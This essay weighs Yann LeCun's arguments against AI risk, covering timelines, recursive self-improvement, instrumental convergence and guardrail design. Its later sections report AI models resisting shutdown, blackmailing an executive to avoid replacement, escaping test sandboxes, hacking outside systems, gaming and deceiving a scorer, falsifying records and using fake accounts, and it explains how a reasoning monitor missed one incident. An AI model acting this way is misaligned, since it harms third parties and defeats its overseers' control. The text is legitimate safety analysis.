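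But the exception covers a great deal. Physics, engineering and economics all use mathematics, and software runs most of the modern world, including AI systems. A machine that did original work in just mathematics and software could be extremely useful or extremely dangerous even if it couldn't do household chores. It is also unclear whether progress will stay within these two fields. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are neither proofs nor programs, but a computer can score them just as quickly, so they fit the reasoning behind LeCun's exception, though not its wording.

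### What has failed and what would settle the rest

| Part of LeCun's case | In December 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Language models only replay what people wrote | Wrong for mathematics and software, as he accepts | Original work in fields without quick checks would sink the rest of it |
| They cannot reason or plan | Wrong for many problems on a screen | Scores that collapse on new games nobody could have trained for |
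| Errors must ruin long answers | Wrong as a general law | A limit on length that more reasoning and checking cannot shift |
| They have no lasting memory | Right about the weights, less so about agents that keep notes | An agent that learns an unfamiliar job over months as well as a new employee |
| They do not understand the physical world | Mostly stands | A robot built on a language model that clears a strange family's table after one demonstration |
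| A JEPA will succeed where they fail | Promising but unproven | Reliable success at long tasks on physical robots, with far less data than its rivals need |

The tests in the last two rows are the most important still to come, and both could succeed. Developers can also combine the two designs, and if a combination is what finally works, each side will be able to say it was right. LeCun's colleagues have already joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos.

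LeCun can also defend the literal wording of his May 2025 statement, that *just* scaling up language models would not be enough. Besides scaling up, the companies train models to reason at length, reward them for answers that pass a check, let them run programs and give them files for notes. Someone could argue that the result is no longer simply a language model, and that the additions show LeCun was right about what was missing.

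That defence preserves his technical claim but undermines his reply to Leike. In 2024 he said there was not even a hint of a design. A language model with these additions is at least a hint, since it has already outdone the best mathematicians on problems they had worked on for generations, though it may still prove useless for physical tasks such as kitchen work. Leike was worried about whatever the companies would build, whether or not people still call it a language model.

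## How soon, and what makes the work urgent

In May 2024 Leike called for urgent work on controlling future AI and LeCun dismissed the urgency, but neither defined "urgent". Work is urgent when waiting raises the chance that the danger arrives before the protection is ready. That depends on both how soon the danger will arrive and how long the protection takes to build, so a forecast date isn't enough to show whether work is urgent. If a dangerous system were certain to arrive in three years and protection took six months to build, people could safely wait two years before starting, but they would have to start today if the system were thirty years away and protection took thirty years.

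### A worked example

Suppose protection takes 10 years to build, and a dangerous system has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 8 years, a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 15 years, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 30 years. If people start now, they finish in year 10 and have a 20 per cent chance of being late, because only the 8-year case comes sooner. If they start in 10 years, they finish in year 20 and are late in the 15-year case too, which raises the chance of being late to 50 per cent.

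The average arrival date in this example is about 21 years away. Someone who planned only for that date would think it safe to wait ten years, but waiting would more than double the chance of being late. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on threats to humanity's survival, recommends in *Broad Timelines* planning for a wide range of dates. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world.

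LeCun could object that the example counts every year of work equally, even though work done before anyone has a design may be worth very little. The table therefore shows the results for people who start now if the design appears in ten years and a year of work before then is worth only part of a year afterwards. If the system instead arrives in year 8, protection is late either way. The last column replaces the three dates with an equal chance of arrival in each of the next thirty years.

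| Value of a year's work before the design | Protection ready | Chance of being late, three dates | Chance of being late, any of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full year | Year 10 | 20% | 33% |
| 60% of a year | Year 14 | 20% | 47% |
| 20% of a year | Year 18 | 50% | 60% |
| Nothing | Year 20 | 50% | 67% |

The bottom row shows the results of waiting ten years. In the last column, starting now lowers the chance of being late by 33 percentage points if early work is fully useful, but by only 7 points if it is worth a fifth as much. With the three fixed dates, early work worth a fifth as much makes no difference. If LeCun is right about the value of early work, he is also right that most of the case for starting now disappears.

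LeCun advises waiting for a design rather than for a fixed number of years. If the safety work takes ten years, this works as long as at least ten years pass between the design and a dangerous system. If only two years pass, people who wait for the design will finish eight years late, no matter when it appears. If a year of research before the design is worth a fifth of a year after it, research would have to start forty years before the design to make up those eight years. Lengthening the two years would then help more than starting research early.

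Ord took up the same problem in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. One reason to wait is that people see distant threats less clearly and so aim their work less well. Ord called this nearsightedness, and it is close to LeCun's point. Other considerations favour an early start. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is young, and people who improve their skills or recruit colleagues early get the benefit for longer. Some work also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the last minute doesn't help much.

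He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their methods and building the field. That decade ended in July 2024, two months after Leike resigned. The argument for early preparation therefore does not show that the same preparation is still the best use of time, especially if little time remains.

### Forecasts up to August 2026

LeCun expects human-level AI sooner than his tone suggests. In early 2024 he told Lex Fridman that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he wrote on X that it would take several years if not a decade. He thought this agreed with Sam Altman's estimate of several thousand days, but warned that it could take far longer. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current type of language model in three to five years.

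The decade in LeCun's October 2024 estimate ends in 2034. If protection takes ten years to develop, work on it needed to start about when he gave that estimate. He therefore disagrees with Leike less about the date than about how long protection takes, since he expects engineers to develop it along with the machine.

Other forecasters used to expect a longer wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reported that the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2041. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had moved the date by which she gave even odds of AI that would transform society from 2050 to 2040.

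In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker later attacked for its rapid medical cures. They drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

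*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

Their forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The next update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), changed the dates only slightly but introduced a better method. The group had been extrapolating the length of the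 programming tasks that AI can complete, without knowing what length would be enough to replace a programmer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double, so programmers who work 1.5 times as fast would later work twice as fast, and then three times.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported on whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

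The main measure combines scores on many tests into a single index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

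METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. They thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Human researchers can produce sudden jumps too. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* records that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in its earlier Mythos model to human researchers, not to AI assistance.

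Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

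METR, which took no payment for its review, thought Anthropic's August report had played down the acceleration, though readers may suspect that Anthropic wanted its progress to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

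### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

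Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures meant AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gave a date by the end of 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles gave late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
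- Their full model, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

These dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, since they rely heavily on evidence from one company. The full model had also done badly, as even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November 2026. Either the model was wrong about something important or METR's estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation. Their expected dates had moved later and then earlier again in nineteen months, which is a good reason to treat each as provisional.

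The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's report and Anthropic's statement that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

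Patel's main reason was the success of AI in mathematics. Ord had pointed out that AI could prove theorems but showed little sign of producing profound new questions. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model and doesn't need a theory of why it works. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore achieve a great deal.

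Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before Leike joined, was more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 per cent chance that runaway progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, although he expected robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

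Even Erdil's later dates leave little room for delay if protection takes ten years. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish about four years before his median date. If it began in 2030, it would have about an even chance of finishing too late.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

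1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training power keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
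2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

   speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers need four to nine times the labour to work two to three times as fast. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the remaining ones take more effort. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

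Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. The match offers limited reassurance, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their effect.

If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, progress could keep accelerating. If one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, any number of generations would fit into two years. If each takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, they would fit into ten years. But if no generation can take less than six months, progress eventually stops accelerating, though it stays fast. Even fairly weak feedback could greatly shorten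 the time LeCun expects between the first design and a dangerous machine.

METR's findings convinced Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. For that feedback to work, better AI must do more research work, that work must lead to more useful research overall, and the research must produce better AI. The recent speed-up was strong evidence for the first step, but he learned less from it about the other two.

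### Computing power and experiments as limits

More researchers, human or artificial, won't help much if they are all waiting for chips to test their ideas on. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to show that better AI could keep getting large improvements from a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson replies that progress has already roughly doubled without running into that limit, which counts against the view that the limit applies almost at once. He still finds it plausible that it will apply later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, in which case companies could not find them quickly without larger training runs.

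Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that extra computing power for experiments has already done much of the work. METR ruled out faster growth in the power used for training, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula much like Cotra's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles, but someone who wrongly assumed that computing power had stayed the same would conclude that labour had risen about 3.5 times. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to give faster researchers more chips, and calculates that accounting for the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

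This objection changes the explanation for the faster progress more than it changes the dates. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause, and progress still doubled. But the objection weakens the case for endless acceleration, because copying AI is far easier than building chip factories. It also means limits on computing power for research could be an effective way to slow progress.

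Another objection is that AI research involves more than programming. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord doubted that faster programming would bring human-level AI much closer, because the research also needs strategic decisions and new designs. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a criticism from Cindy Wu, who argues that much of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a test that a machine cannot cheat. A model can practise on such a test only after somebody has devised it.

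Patel answers that some good tests already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also concluded from a commissioned study that better training data had contributed more to basic language model training since 2019 than better designs had. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and computer-generated text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. He makes a good case that AI can automate much of this research, but the protection depends on knowing whether a system is safe, and it is less clear that a high score on his tests would show that.

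AI could speed up safety research too, as Leike hopes, but laws, institutions and long trials are harder to speed up. Suppose that without AI's help, a dangerous system is eight years away and protection against it takes ten years, six for research and four for everything else. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the system arrives in four years and protection takes seven, so protection comes three years late instead of two. Even if AI made the safety research ten times as fast, protection would take 4.6 years and arrive about seven months too late.

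## Whether a smarter system would resist control

How much protection people need depends partly on whether a very capable machine would let them correct it and switch it off. LeCun expects it would. He thinks a machine would resist only if it wanted to dominate, and he sees no reason for engineers to give it that desire.

### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection gave animals goals that helped them survive and reproduce. Human ancestors were social and often violent primates whose intelligence helped them gain rank and mates, so people tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together. AI never went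 through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun think it "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun suggest that seeking dominance is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence, and they cite other clever animals as examples. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear ranks, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In his "apex species" post, reported by The Decoder, LeCun also argued that AI is not designed to compete with people for the same resources.

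These examples are good evidence that a clever animal need not want power, but they don't show that it is harmless. Orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people clear their forests for timber and palm oil. The loggers want the land and are far more capable than the animals living on it, but they have no urge to dominate them. An AI might likewise need electricity, chips or money that people also want, whatever its designers intended.

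Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the claim about evolution. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he argues that competition between corporations and between militaries already works like natural selection, and will make AI systems selfish and inclined to seek dominance. But the outcome depends on what the competition rewards. Dog breeders selected for tameness, and customers will mostly prefer an obedient AI. Hendrycks's argument is stronger if the systems that win are those that get results by taking shortcuts nobody sees.

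### The robot that fetches coffee

The more common objection to LeCun doesn't involve evolution. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The argument from there to a loss of control has five steps:

1. The system has a goal, and chooses its actions by how much they help to reach it.
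2. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more money, computing power or access.
3. A capable system can work this out for itself.
4. It will therefore resist attempts to switch it off or change it, unless its goal includes a stronger reason not to.
5. If it is far more capable than people, it will succeed.

None of these steps involves a wish to dominate. Hinton gave a version of the argument in September 2026, the month he briefed American senators on AI. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them", and that they may derive sub-goals that make them want to get rid of people.

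Stuart Russell had put the point to LeCun in a Facebook discussion of the 2019 article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person intervenes is *p*, then

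expected reward if the robot leaves the person alone = 1 − p

expected reward if it presses the button = 1

The robot does better by pressing the button, however small *p* is. Russell stressed that it needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" to reach that decision.

Zador replied that attacking was the robot's best choice only because Russell had assumed it carried no risk. Real people might fight back, and if attacking them has a chance *c* of ruining the task, the robot should attack only when *c* is smaller than *p*. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself more gently, for example by putting a force field around its off switch. Zador was right that the example doesn't make killing likely. But Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off, which the force field would produce.

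LeCun proposed changing the reward so that the penalty for hurting a person is greater than *p*, in which case the robot leaves the person alone. He returned to his comparison with a car that has no brakes, asking, "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The fix works in this toy problem, but the penalty covers only what the designer thought of. The robot could still lock the door or hide or disable the switch, and each of these would earn the full reward unless the designer had penalized it too.

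LeCun also argued that sub-goals are much weaker drives than built-in goals. Otherwise, he reasoned, orangutans would try to dominate as a means to other ends. This claim seems doubtful for people, who spend much of their lives earning money even though they did not evolve to want it for its own sake. Orangutans are also solitary, so they have little to gain from dominating each other.

A better objection concerns the first step, because Russell's calculation describes a perfect maximiser of one fixed reward. A language model learns from text, human judgements and practice on scored tasks, and may end up with habits that only partly resemble a goal. Researchers can't work out mathematically how closely such a system behaves like the coffee robot, so they have to observe what it does.

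### The rest of the 2019 exchange

LeCun listed other protections besides brakes. He said that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that engineers could add new terms to its objective if it misbehaved. He also said that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a person can be killed by a virus. Finally, he proposed building a second machine designed only to neutralise rogue ones. He claimed it would win every time with similar computing power because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

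Some of these arguments are sensible, but the one about delivered coffee applies only to jobs with a clear end. Running a company or defending a network has no clear end, and an agent that isn't sure it has succeeded may keep going. The claim about specialised machines is too strong, since general-purpose language models have replaced many single-purpose programs, such as those for translation. The guardian would also need a well-chosen objective.

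As proof that people correct their mistakes, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his own argument. LeCun had called it unbelievably stupid to give a super-powerful machine a bad objective, yet his own employer had given one to a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun considered this unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

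By the end, the participants agreed on a good deal. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both dangerous enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio, who was trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to accept the remaining risk.

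In 2019, LeCun told Bengio that they were arguing about the sex of angels without "a hint of a beginning of a design", a phrase he used almost unchanged against Leike in 2024. Also in 2019, he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned in advance to do a task and could not depart from what they had learned. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that devised new strategies in the real world. That was a fair description at the time, but it no longer was by the summer of 2026.

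### Guardrails by construction

LeCun's own remedy is the system with hard-wired guardrails that he described to TIME. He calls this objective-driven AI, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). The system would use a world model, like those his company is developing, to predict the result of each possible plan. It would then solve a problem of this form:

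choose the plan with the lowest task cost, provided that no guardrail cost exceeds its limit

Companies train language models to follow safety rules, and the models usually do, but a clever prompt or an unusual situation can still lead them to break the rules. LeCun's planner would instead check every plan against its guardrails before acting, and no prompt could make it skip the check. This would be a real improvement if engineers can build it.

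But the check is only as reliable as the prediction and the guardrail. A world model that drops unpredictable details might drop one that matters to somebody's safety. A guardrail against hurting people also needs a definition of "hurt" that the machine can calculate. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, of which 10,000 would hurt somebody, and the guardrail recognises 99.9 per cent of the harmful ones, so that ten get through. A planner that picked at random would almost never choose one of those ten, but this one picks the plan that scores best on its objective, and a plan may score well precisely because it hurts somebody in a way the guardrail misses. The more plans the planner searches, the more likely it is to find one like this.

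Zador and LeCun cite Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, although many of Asimov's stories are about how such laws go wrong. Russell objects that people can't fully specify what they want, and this applies to guardrails as well as goals. In the 2019 exchange, Richard Mallah added that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

LeCun said that part of the objective should be trainable, so that handlers could teach a machine much as parents teach a child. This would make the guardrails more flexible than hard-wired rules but less certain, because a learned rule can fail in situations unlike those in the training. He also suggested that powerful AI could set the objectives of other powerful AI, as in some image generators, where one network judges another's output by learning to spot fakes. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased,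 and that a system trained against a judge that never changes doesn't learn properly.

Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose a robot cares only about its owner's interests, and thinks a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance of being worth minus 20. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If she can recognise a bad plan and stop it, the average rises to 8, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best, and weakens if she often makes mistakes. Someone also has to define her interests well enough for a machine to learn them. Bengio liked the approach, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a system as general as a language model.

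### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of sixteen models from several companies. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80 per cent or more. The models almost never tried blackmail when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals. Claude's rate fell to 37 per cent when it was given instructions that included not using personal information as leverage.

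Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, although the researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way out. Claude may also have been playing a role in a scenario that was obviously fictional. In a version of the test that asked it to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the cases where it said the situation was real and 7 per cent of those where it said it was a test. If these statements reflected how it was treating the situation, this is evidence that play-acting was not the whole explanation.

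A second experiment, by the non-profit Palisade Research, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. Models worked through simple mathematics problems and were warned that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined the set-up and suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. When they told the models that accepting the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped.

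LeCun could fairly cite that as a case where better instructions removed an apparent survival instinct. But it doesn't show how models behave when nobody has foreseen the conflict. Several companies found that out by accident the following year.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents bypassed both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. An internal research model was responsible for most of this activity.

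Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on an unpaid investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

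The agents were trying to pass their test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among them. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Most of them already had the correct answer through cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it as well. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of hacking didn't improve their scores. LeCun had said that a robot becomes harmless once it has delivered the coffee, but these agents kept hacking after they had the answers because they weren't sure the answers would be accepted.

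Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the board at the time quickly joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Agents also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and none mentioned deceiving people.

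Some of this resembles the sub-goals in Russell's argument. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. But they showed little sign of a survival instinct. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which predicts self-preservation only when survival serves the goal.

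The incident is harder to reconcile with LeCun's assurance that machines will have the drives people build in. Nobody at OpenAI decided to build an agent that probes forbidden systems. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training then reinforced it because cheating sometimes earned a high score.

### Anthropic's models on the open internet

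After OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which models performing hacking exercises had broken into real systems. The models had been told there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the episode. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

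At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but in September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It found that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

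The change of mind came partly from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the original record, changed its input, and counted how often it continued.

| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence separately | It judged 79% to come from real systems, against about 1% during the incident |
| Added stronger signs that the target was real, just before it settled on its plan | It said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead in about 45% of runs either way |
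| Told it flatly that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
| Reminded it which systems were in scope, immediately before it acted | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

The second row is the most worrying, because the model's behaviour stayed the same even though its stated belief changed. The third row is encouraging, because a plain statement was enough to stop the attack. The last two rows suggest that the model kept going because it had already started. Anthropic used other AI models to classify many of the answers, and the edited records could not fully reproduce the original conditions, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the exact percentages.

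Anthropic also tested AI programs that monitor other AI, the nearest thing to LeCun's guardian machine. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended limits and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Using fake accounts was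 an attempt to deceive an outsider, even if the model hid nothing from the testers.

### Rival readings of the incidents

LeCun thinks that bad engineering explains all of this. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He is largely right about prevention. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' guardrails to see what they could do without them. Two leading companies thus left out safeguards for a test, which LeCun couldn't imagine anyone doing in 2019, and neither noticed in time that its agents had got out.

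LeCun's other claim, that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", depends on what he means by "asked". OpenAI asked its agents to attack particular test programs, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the instructions did not cover Hugging Face. If LeCun means that the agents pursued the score they were trained to pursue, he is right, but Russell's coffee robot also does damage by competently pursuing its goal. The claim fits Anthropic's incidents better, because none of those prompts specified which systems were off limits.

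Zack Korman shares LeCun's emphasis. His *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare data portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, by writing to Medicare's public inbox. Korman argues that people who fear extinction define superintelligence as able to defeat any security, which leaves alignment as the only hope and makes ordinary security look pointless. He is right that a definition can't show what real machines will be able to do, and no alignment research would have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. But companies can work on both problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and faults in the models.

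Gary Marcus doubts that AI will kill everyone, but he still thinks the fault lies in the agents. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he compares them to cars with defective brakes and wants companies to withdraw the agents until they can be fixed.

Sealing the tests properly would prevent most of the damage under either interpretation, so fewer incidents wouldn't show which one was right. Other observations distinguish between them better.

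| Observation | If bad test environments are the whole cause | If the models are misaligned too | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models face the same flawed test | They behave much alike | Some misbehave far more | About 80% of runs for Mythos 5, about 30% for two newer models |
| Testers allow internet access on purpose | Agents stay within the task | Some go beyond it | Mythos 5 went beyond it in 9 of 43 runs |
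| Agents receive a clear limit | They keep to it | They drift back to the task | Mythos 5 often drifted within three turns |
| The company restores its normal safeguards | Misbehaviour all but disappears | It becomes rarer but persists | Attempts fell by a factor of more than 100 in one OpenAI test |

The first three rows favour Anthropic's reading, but they come mostly from one unusually bad model. The last row is LeCun's best evidence, but a hundredfold drop may not be enough for a widely used product. If safeguards cut failures from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a million runs a day would still produce a thousand failures a day.

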